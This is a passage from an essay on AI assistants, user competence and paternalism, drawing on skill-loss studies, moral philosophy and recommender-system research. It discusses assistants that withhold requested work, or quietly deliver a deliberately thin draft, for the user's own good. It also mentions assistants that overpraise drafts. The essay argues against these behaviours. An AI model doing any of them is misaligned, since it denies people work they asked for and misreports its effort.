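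People who said that a skill had declined did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic guesses that they had begun to count the assistant's abilities as their own. If so, a fundraiser could forget how to build a budget and feel no less confident, at least until the assistant was unavailable. But Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so they may equally have lost a skill that they knew was unimportant.

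People who felt more capable were also more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude than to work through them with it. We would expect the opposite if delegating always undermined confidence. Perhaps capable people are better at delegating, or have more work worth delegating. Those who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit also tended to feel more capable, but the link weakened once Anthropic accounted for some people giving high ratings to everything.

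To test whether AI caused any of this, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Most of them used AI mainly to get things done. Those who gave it up for 14 days became less lonely and spent more time with others. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

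For the applicant, this might mean asking a colleague to read the draft. The colleague might be a worse editor than the assistant, but might know the funder or want to join the project. We would learn much more about competence from a similar trial that tested skill before and after than from another survey. The trial would need to last longer than two weeks, since few people forget how to write a budget in that time.

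### The outcomes compared

The third premise is true if results can improve with AI help while something else gets worse. Bastani and colleagues found that skill can get worse in this way, and Chi and colleagues found the same for confidence and motivation. The premise doesn't require AI help to be harmful in general, and the cover-letter experiments are good evidence that it isn't. The evidence is weakest on effects over years, which matter most to someone deciding whether to learn a skill at all.

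In the table, "unaided capability" means what people could do when tested without AI, except where noted. A dash means the findings discussed here don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Result with AI | Unaided capability | Confidence or felt authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, personal goals | Better-formed goals, but fewer people acted on them | – | Less ownership and less confidence |
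| Shen and Tamkin, programming | No clear gain in speed | Lower quiz scores | – |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 | Better practice scores | Lower exam scores | Students didn't notice that they had learned less |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | Much better practice scores | About the same | Students thought they had done better than they had |
| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | – | Better writing | – |
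| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | – | Higher maths scores | – |
| Liu and colleagues, US university | Lower final grades, which may include work done with help | Unclear, for the same reason | – |
| Fernandes and colleagues, logic problems | Higher scores than an earlier group without AI | – | People overestimated their scores |
| Harari and Amir, imagined help at work | – | – | Unrequested help felt threatening |
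| Anthropic, Claude users | – | Untested; more people reported gains than losses | Small fall in felt capability, cause unknown |

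## When support for competence becomes paternalism

AI help can improve people's work while leaving them less able to do it alone, so an assistant has reason to consider their ability as well as the result. That doesn't mean it may act on this concern. How the applicant spends the two weeks, and whether they ever learn to write an application, are decisions about the applicant's own life. The fourth premise is that an assistant can support people's competence without wrongly overriding such decisions. If it can't, the first premise is of little use either, because an assistant could then give weight to people's long-term good only by overruling them.

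### What paternalism is

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom in order to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, notes that Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed people to reason with someone, persuade them or plead with them. An assistant that followed Mill could argue that learning to write applications is worth two weeks of evenings, but would have to leave the decision to the applicant.

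Gerald Dworkin gives a more precise definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards a person, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

1. It interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person hasn't consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off, or otherwise serve their interests or values.

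Suppose the applicant asks for a finished application and the assistant replies with a writing exercise, saying this will be better for them in the long run. The second and third conditions hold. The first is doubtful because the applicant can still write the application alone or ask another assistant, just as a consultant who offers only coaching doesn't interfere with anyone by saying so.

The first condition is easier to establish if the assistant writes a thin draft without saying so, hoping the applicant will improve it. Dworkin's examples of interference include lying and withholding information a person has a right to. The applicant will take the draft for the assistant's best work and plan the fortnight accordingly. They haven't consented, because they don't know the assistant held back.

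Paternalism that meets all three conditions may still be justified. Mill discussed a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because they don't share a language, a "soft" paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a "hard" paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. In Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism, we may give information to people who aren't acting fully voluntarily, or point out flaws in their reasoning, but we must respect what they then choose voluntarily.

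For the applicant, the equivalent of the damaged bridge might be an interview. If the funder questions shortlisted applicants about their budgets and this applicant doesn't know this, the assistant should tell them before writing a budget they can't explain. A soft paternalist would stop there. If the applicant says they will study the budget on the train, the assistant should write it. A hard paternalist might still insist on coaching, but would need a benefit large enough to justify it, and learning to write a budget is a much smaller benefit than avoiding a fall from a bridge.

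### Replacing someone's judgment

Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, quoted in Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, doesn't require any interference with liberty. On her definition, someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they (1) aim to affect that person or something within that person's legitimate control, (2) substitute their own judgment or agency for that person's, (3) do so on a matter that concerns that person's own interests or is that person's to control, and (4) do so because they consider their own judgment or agency likely to be better in some respect. Shiffrin thinks this motive explains why paternalism insults competent people.

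Cornell describes a dinner host who leaves out dessert because the guests are getting a little overweight. The guests had no right to dessert and can buy one on the way home, but the omission still seems paternalistic, though it wouldn't if the host were saving money. By the same reasoning, an assistant that withholds the application because the applicant would learn more by writing it is acting paternalistically, even if ten other assistants would write it. An assistant that provides the thin draft also substitutes its judgment for the applicant's, and hides that it is doing so.

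It is unclear whether an assistant has motives in Shiffrin's sense, but the developer who trained it to coach had a reason for doing so. Cholbi also compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without meaning to. Cornell holds that a paternalistic act is wrong because it expresses the view that the other person can't judge well for themselves. An applicant who asks for an application and gets a worksheet may well take it that way, whatever is happening inside the model.

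Cornell also argues that gentle pressure can be worse than open force. In one example, a husband cancels his overworked wife's Friday meeting, announces that he has rented a sailing boat, and steers her out of the office. In another, the husband always respects his wife's decisions but hides her phone, delays her messages and prompts their daughter to call her at work. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, though his wife can more easily resist him. The same objection applies to an assistant. It is better for the assistant to say once, frankly, that the applicant should write the project section themselves than to ask a "quick question" before every paragraph.

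How much an intervention matters also depends on which part of a decision it affects. Cholbi describes three powers people use in deciding: seeing an option as worth considering, weighing it against others, and carrying out the choice. An assistant could interfere with the first by never mentioning that it can write applications, and with the second by exaggerating how much funders dislike AI-written text. If the applicant has already decided to learn, making a finished draft hard to get would interfere only with the third. Cholbi considers this the least serious of the three, because the applicant is still pursuing their own aim. This is a reason to treat people differently if they have said they want to learn.

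### Nudges and boosts

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a mild paternalism they call nudging. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently. It must be easy to avoid, and it can't forbid any option or significantly change the financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere. An assistant also has to respond to an open request somehow, and might nudge the applicant by listing "work on it together" above "write it for me". Many nudges aren't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, since a warning label, for instance, doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty.

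Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with "boosts", which aim to improve people's competence to make their own choices. They describe a trial in which Drexler and colleagues taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. This training improved the owners' financial practices more than standard accounting lessons did. A similar rule for the applicant might be to name the activity that each budget item pays for.

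Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts by what happens when the intervention ends. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. By this test, much of what an assistant might call coaching would count as a nudge. A reminder to include pension contributions improves this year's budget, but an applicant who always gets the reminder may never learn to include them without it.

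Boosts need people's cooperation, so they have to be visible, and people can decline them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, especially nudges that bypass deliberation. But they concede that including boosts in a compulsory school curriculum would curtail students' autonomy. An assistant that withholds the application until the applicant has finished an exercise curtails autonomy in the same way, on a smaller scale.

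Offering a boost that nobody requested is therefore not paternalistic in itself. Cholbi does think some offers are paternalistic, such as bribing people to do what is good for them, because a bribe gives them a reason unrelated to the merits of the act. An offer to explain budgets isn't a bribe, but it could still be disrespectful. Cholbi notes that even good reasons can show mistrust if someone gives them at the wrong time or in the wrong tone. A fifth offer of coaching on the night of the deadline would show that kind of mistrust. Harari and Amir's finding that unrequested help made people feel less competent is another reason to offer it sparingly.

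Some philosophers doubt that boosts are morally better than nudges. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, describe the distinction as one "without a normative difference". Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, argues that understanding and good outcomes can conflict. Screening 200 women for breast cancer saves one life and leads to unnecessary treatment for three women. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish a very clear diagram of these figures, and Bovens wonders whether it feared that women would refuse screening. If so, he suggests, we might want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

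Coaching the applicant could have a similar downside, since it might lose them the grant. But unlike a health service, which addresses millions of people, an assistant can ask this applicant whether learning or getting the grant matters more to them. Bovens also observes that people can exercise their autonomy by letting someone else nudge them, as when someone asks their spouse to plan healthier meals. An applicant who asks an assistant to hold back its answers is also choosing to be nudged. That nudge respects them more than a compulsory lesson would, even though the lesson is a boost.

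### The case for doing only what people ask

An assistant could avoid most of these difficulties by doing what people ask and nothing more. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes two general arguments against paternalism that would support this rule. One is that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences.

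The argument from consequences seems especially strong for AI assistants. A friend who urges the applicant to learn probably knows what else is going on in their life, while the assistant may have only a page of notes. A popular assistant trained on a mistaken idea of what is good for applicants would also repeat the mistake with all of them, whereas a friend's mistake affects one person. And an applicant who wants coaching can ask for it in a sentence.

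But it's unclear how an assistant following the rule should respond to "help me with my application", and people can't ask for things they don't know about. Taken literally, the rule would even bar the assistant from mentioning the interview. Its defenders would presumably allow that, since the applicant wants to win the grant, but then they are letting the applicant's wider aims inform the answer. The rule works better as a limit on what an assistant may refuse or withhold than as a guide to what it may mention.

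### Choosing to be challenged

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefits of a more demanding assistant with users' consent. They propose that developers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. In this mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it or change its role.

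A concierge would write the application for the applicant. A collaborator might set out two versions of the project and ask which to develop. A coach would ask the applicant to draft the case first. If the applicant asked for a finished version, the coach might reply that they had wanted to manage alone next year, but the applicant could still insist. By Cholbi's reasoning, the coach's challenges are not paternalistic if the applicant chose the coach, because the applicant's own judgment authorised them.

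Some people think training on immediate preferences is the best general approach, because most people want an assistant that isn't intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that their mode would be added without changing the default. Others object that tracking people's long-term outcomes is unreliable and threatens their privacy. The paper's reply is that tracking should be minimal and voluntary, and that developers already optimise for substitutes such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. Others say better product design would be enough, but Anderson and colleagues think training a model to win approval would keep undermining its assigned role. A model assigned to coach an applicant, for example, might soon start overpraising the applicant's draft.

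The remaining objection is that any such mode imposes contested values. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, transparency and the right to override, but concede that defaults, labels and menu wording can still steer people and should be audited. This concession matters because many people never change a default, which is why automatic enrolment in pensions works. Dworkin reports a study of end-of-life care in which telling people that the default had been chosen for its effectiveness did not weaken its effect. A concierge default would leave many people who would prefer a coach without one, while a coach default would give people challenges they didn't choose. Asking everyone to choose at the start would help, though the names "coach" and "concierge" aren't neutral.

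The proposal also covers less than it first seems to, because Anderson and colleagues are mainly concerned with relationships, hard decisions and self-improvement. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and many other productivity tasks. A request for help with a funding application may involve both, since writing the application looks like a productivity task and learning to write one is self-improvement. They also want the mode to notice when users depend on it for ordinary decisions, describe the pattern and ask whether they want it to play another role. Someone has to decide how much dependence deserves a comment. Their comparison with a parent who sometimes refuses a child's requests for candy doesn't help here, since the applicant is an adult.

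### What people would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, meaning after informed thought and free of pressure. According to *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2018), supporters of both nudges and boosts judge what is good for people by those people's own reflected attitudes. Relying on those attitudes may not settle how much dependence is too much, but it is more respectful than assuming that everyone should be able to write a budget.

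But if the assistant decides what an applicant would endorse without asking them, it replaces their judgment with its own guess about what they would think if they were better informed. *Internal and external paternalism* allows that an act can be paternalistic even if it promotes what a person's "true or ideal self" would value. In one of the paper's cases, Mr R., who is paralysed, asks to be disconnected from his ventilator. He is fully capable of making the decision, but an intern argues that the trauma has distorted his identity, so he isn't thinking in terms of his long-held values. The intern may be right, but anyone who dislikes a decision can make the same argument, so a claim about someone's true self needs evidence beyond the decision itself.

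The obvious remedy is to ask people whether they want help, though their answers may depend on when they are asked. An applicant who refuses coaching but gets it anyway may be glad of it afterwards, partly because nobody likes to think they have wasted two weeks, but that doesn't mean they consented to it.

The assistant may also have shaped the applicant's reflection. If it has spent three years writing every application for them, they may have come to think that nobody sensible writes their own. If it has instead coached them and praised each improvement, they may think that accepting a finished draft is lazy. Either way, they would probably endorse whatever the assistant had been doing. Dworkin discusses a criterion under which a nudge limits people's autonomy if, once they knew about it, they would reject it and it would stop working. A developer could apply this criterion by telling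 some users how the assistant had been steering them and checking whether they still approved.

Relying on an assistant for a long time can change what people want, even if nobody steers them. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when it has adjusted to fit what a person can get. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An applicant who used to want to write well, but now says it never mattered, may have given up on something that seems out of reach, or may have discovered that they would rather run the project. It would help to know whether they would still turn down the skill if they could learn it in an afternoon.

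Preferences for independence can be adaptive too. Someone who could never afford help may have learned to take pride in managing without it, and may now refuse an assistant that would free up their evenings. If an assistant challenges only the preference for help, it is promoting its own view of a good life. In both cases, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to tell people about an alternative or let them try it, not a reason to overrule them.

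### Five people who want the answer

If an assistant refuses to write a university student's essay only because the student would learn more by writing it, its reason is paternalistic. Refusing because submitting the essay would deceive the examiners isn't paternalistic, since the reason isn't the student's own good. By enrolling, students arguably consent to policies that the university announces, such as providing a tutor that withholds answers, but they don't obviously consent to an assistant's own ideas about how much they should struggle. If an adult student wants the answers to practice problems that nobody will mark, the assistant can mention that students in Bastani and colleagues' trial who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in the exam, and then give the answers. With children, Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism.

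When an expert grant-writer asks for help with a chore, such as formatting forty references, the assistant has no reason to mention learning. Even a polite offer to teach them would be slightly insulting. If the same grant-writer had handed over every budget for a year, the assistant might reasonably say once that this could make it harder for them to spot mistakes.

The third person, a charity director in crisis, lost their partner last week and has an application due tomorrow. Grief may make the director's choices less than fully voluntary, but that doesn't justify coaching, and the assistant should write the application. If the director also asks for a letter closing the charity, a soft paternalist would want the assistant to ask whether the letter could wait. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which people told an assistant about their distress or lack of sleep and it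 stayed just as enthusiastic and collaborative. The role someone chose for the assistant before a crisis may be wrong for them now, and if they are in danger, getting them help from other people matters more than any role.

A dyslexic applicant may dictate ideas and have the assistant turn them into prose every time. Counting how much the assistant writes would make this look like heavy dependence. An assistant that insisted on coaching them to manage alone would be like the aide who insists on dressing practice, and might keep them from applying. But the assistant also shouldn't assume that they don't want to learn. They might want it to write the sentences and teach them budgeting. Explaining away a disabled person's preferences as adaptive is close to what the intern did to Mr R, and the assistant should be slow to do it.

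The last applicant asked in March to learn and not just get answers. In June, an hour before a deadline, they ask for the finished budget. Cholbi discusses Ulysses contracts, in which psychiatric patients consent in advance to treatment when they are incompetent, and argues that even forcible treatment under such a contract isn't paternalistic. The March request was a little like a Ulysses contract, but a tired applicant is still competent, so the June request should prevail. The assistant can briefly mention the earlier request, write the budget, and offer to go through it after the deadline. If the applicant had said in March to refuse them even if they begged, the assistant could ask them to confirm the June request first, since they had asked for some resistance. They should still be able to cancel the arrangement.

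### When the fourth premise holds

An assistant can avoid wrongful paternalism if its concern for competence affects what it asks, offers and mentions, but not what it secretly withholds. This also limits what the first premise can allow. The fourth premise holds on the following conditions:

- The assistant carries out a clear request as well as it can, or says openly what it is leaving out.
- When it suggests that people do more themselves, it gives a reason based on something they have said they want or a fact they may not know.
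- People can refuse in a few words, and the assistant doesn't raise the matter again unless something has changed.
- If it withholds answers for the person's own good, the person has agreed to this, or a teacher or someone else with authority over the setting has openly made it a rule. Adults can cancel any arrangement they made for themselves.
- If it doubts that someone is choosing voluntarily, it checks, and then respects a voluntary choice. (Serious danger to the person's life may justify more than this, but a badly written application doesn't.)

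Developers still have to decide what an assistant should do by default when a request is open-ended and the user doesn't want to answer questions. They could base the default on what users in similar situations say they want, then ask those users again after they have tried the alternatives.

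## What recommender systems show about optimising for wellbeing

Social media companies such as Facebook and YouTube have to choose what to show billions of people, who often haven't said what they want. They do this with recommender systems, most of which learn mainly from what people click on. But companies have also tried to favour posts that are good for people or that people say they value, and outside researchers have tested other approaches. This work is the longest record of attempts to make software optimise for something better than clicks.

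### How a feed learns what to show

People on Twitter, now X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see advertisements, but that goal is too vague to determine which of two posts should come first. The system therefore relies on engagement, meaning actions the company can count, such as clicking, commenting, sharing or watching to the end.

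The system works in a loop. It starts by predicting how likely a person is to do each of these things with each post. It then combines the predictions into a score, which in its simplest form is

score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

P(click) is the predicted chance of a click, and each weight *w* sets how much that kind of engagement counts toward a post's score. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Engineers typically test a new set of weights by trying it on some users for a week or two and comparing those users with the rest. The system then retrains on what people did with the posts it showed them, so its rankings affect its later predictions.

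*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in practice, based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Real rankings often have hundreds of extra terms. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. But this doesn't show whether they were worse off.

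### When more use means less value

A platform designed only to serve its users' welfare could still misread what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

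In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is still interested, each post is worth *v* on average, and reading it takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each post, the considered self wants to go on with probability *q*. With probability *p*, which they call "moreishness", the post appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves to the next one without thinking about leaving.

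A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the considered self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. The second lasts for as long as impulse keeps the person there, an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further posts, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two parts gives

expected posts read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

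If the second figure is negative, the considered self stays away altogether.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. With no moreish posts, a person reads 5 posts and gains 2.5. The table gives the results when the platform changes what it shows.

| Change to the feed | *q* | *p* | Posts read | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Posts hold the person's considered interest for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
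| Posts are moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Posts are very moreish | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Posts are more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that only counts posts can't tell the second row from the third, though one change made the person better off and the other worse off. If the platform kept making its posts more moreish, use would rise steadily until the person suddenly quit. In another of the paper's examples, though, moreish posts are also more enjoyable on reflection, and up to a point people gain from being shown more of them.

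In the model, the considered self's preferences are by definition the person's real ones. This is a simplification, since people can also make worthy plans that wouldn't make them any happier if they kept them. But even without this assumption, it is hard to infer preferences from use. A developer who sees the applicant return with every funding application can't tell from the visits whether the help is excellent or the applicant can no longer manage without it.

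### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 the head of Facebook's News Feed announced that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with friends and family, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that the company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and shares had been falling, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

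Facebook measured meaningful interactions by giving them points. A like was worth 1, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. Ignoring the multipliers, a puppy photo with 200 likes and 3 significant comments would score 290, while a post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes and 30 significant comments, would score 920.

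The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared down long chains, and Facebook did so for political and health posts in 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it would noticeably reduce the count of meaningful interactions, so a measure adopted for the sake of people's wellbeing became a reason to resist other changes meant to help them.

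This evidence has weaknesses. Reporters chose which memos to quote, and the publishers and parties who complained had lost traffic or had rivals to blame. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. There were also some benefits, because posts from close friends were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful.

Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to test the new ranking's effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. That comparison is more reliable than the complaints, but it would miss much of the harm described in them, because if publishers had turned angrier, people with the old ranking were reading their angrier posts too.

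### Asking people what they value

A platform can ask people directly instead of guessing which behaviour is a sign of wellbeing. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth the person's time. Few people see these questions, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to the score. The predictions can be rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. They can still be useful. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding them to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

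Short tests can also mislead. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for one group of users. After a month they were slightly more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time fell for the first few weeks, then rose above its old level within three months. A company that judged either change after two weeks would have been wrong even about its own interests.

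Wellbeing has been much harder to change than activity. Cunningham and colleagues find that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing stayed the same. One platform's staff concluded that "a narrow scope works". They could protect teenagers from unwanted messages, for instance, but struggled to improve people's lives overall.

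#### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the idea behind Kleinberg's model more directly. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to build two recommenders, one for each kind of preference, and tried them on 6,488 new people. The two made different recommendations for 2,504 of them. For example, the one based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

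| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People were also willing to pay more for the service based on ideal preferences and were slightly more inclined to use it again. A company might therefore not lose by giving people what they wish they wanted, although people were studied in only one sitting, so we can't tell whether they would come back.

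The phrase "better off" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Participants read a single article and then said whether it had made them better off, which people may think finance tips are supposed to do. Nobody checked whether they saved any money. A hedonist might say that the other group did better, since they enjoyed their articles more. Similarly, the applicant could feel better off after a lesson on budgets without being any more able to write one.

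#### Audits of Twitter and X

People's considered preferences can have drawbacks too. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten posts from Twitter's ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured posts that were angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Users liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones.

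The researchers then simulated a feed that put the posts each person said they wanted first. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a real platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. Still, the result suggests that someone can sincerely ask for a feed that favours their own side.

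A later audit looked at people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 Americans with their stated values, such as tradition or caring for others. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts tended not to (−0.15). This may be because people reply to posts to argue with them, and the ranking then shows them more such posts. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. However, replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and the researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

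Asking people is therefore better than only watching them, but *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they prefer. It recommends using both, along with other clues to people's state of mind. (How to word such questions for an assistant's users is a separate problem.)

### Six months with other people's rankings

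Most of these studies were short or relied on a company's own tests. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment with 9,386 people during and after the 2024 American election campaign. Volunteers installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The researchers randomly assigned each person the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources.

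Taken together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, about as much as it had been growing every two and a half years. Wellbeing did not change. People rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The added news didn't significantly improve people's knowledge of the news.

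The fall in hostility was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if it had been the only one. But two earlier experiments found changes of similar size. The extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, which would make any effect look smaller. This also weakens the finding on wellbeing, because a ranking that reached phones might have done more.

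Surprisingly, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day, and increased it by about a third of a minute on X. So a feed can be better in some respect without losing the company much of its users' attention. Such a feed may also be less pleasant to read, as coaching can be less pleasant for an applicant who would rather have the finished draft.

### Controls that do nothing

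Platforms could leave the choice to users through settings such as "see less like this". Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, found that such settings can work as placebos. People were more satisfied with an experimental feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls did anything. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random.

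Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, retested this finding in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a fake slider that only shuffled them, or no slider. In the original study, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but here satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points between any two groups. Satisfaction rose only among people who used a slider, and fewer than a third of those who had one used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

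Part of the original effect may not have been a placebo. Vaccaro and colleagues showed people only ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider brought up new posts, which is a real benefit. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason for caution. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice that made no difference, such as one between equivalent lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

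People can therefore feel in control when they aren't, but this feeling is harder to produce than the 2018 study suggested. Even a weak effect is a problem for a developer who judges an assistant by asking people whether they felt in control. An assistant might decide for itself what the applicant's project is for, then ask the applicant to choose between three opening sentences, and the applicant might report a strong sense of authorship. The developer could check for this by changing the applicant's answers to the assistant and seeing how much of the application changes.

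### What carries over to assistants

The most useful lesson for assistants is probably to choose a narrow outcome. If years of work on feeds have barely moved general wellbeing, a developer is unlikely to detect whether coaching on funding applications improves people's lives. It is much easier to test whether applicants can explain their own budgets. An assistant could also affect people's competence without affecting their general wellbeing. Reordering posts is a small change to somebody's day, whereas students in Bastani and colleagues' trial did worse in an exam after practising with ordinary GPT-4.

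Opt-in settings may also reach fewer people than their designers hope. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on hiding the number of likes. Only 0.72% of people hid them when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. This is a problem for the opt-in coach that Anderson and colleagues proposed. An assistant is more likely than a feed to overcome it, because it can ask during a conversation whether someone wants to learn or just wants the draft, while a feed mostly relies on people finding the setting in a menu.

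Time spent is an even worse measure for an assistant than for a feed. An applicant who leaves after ten minutes may have got what they needed or given up, and a long session could be a good lesson or a series of failed attempts to fix the budget.

The model of the two selves also leaves out the effect of past use on what a person gains later, which matters most here. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each post is independent of the last, and they note that models of addiction do include this effect. An assistant does people's work for them, so using it today can change what they can do next year. Even the applicant's considered self might be glad of every draft, and the applicant could still lose a skill they would have wanted to keep. Asking after each draft whether it was worth the applicant's time would not reveal that loss.

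The two kinds of system also differ in who adapts to the score. Facebook's points changed what publishers and politicians wrote. When a developer trains an assistant on a score, it is the assistant's own replies that change, and those replies go to the person whose answers produce the score. A feed can't tell someone that their draft is wonderful just before asking how capable they feel. (An assistant could also gradually change what people want, which raises the question of manipulation.)

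Developers can copy, almost unchanged, the platforms' practice of keeping long-term comparison groups. Some users could consent to stay on an older version of an assistant for a year while others got one that coached more. At the end, both groups could write a short application without help, for reviewers who didn't know which version each person had used.

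## How raising a self-efficacy score can become manipulation

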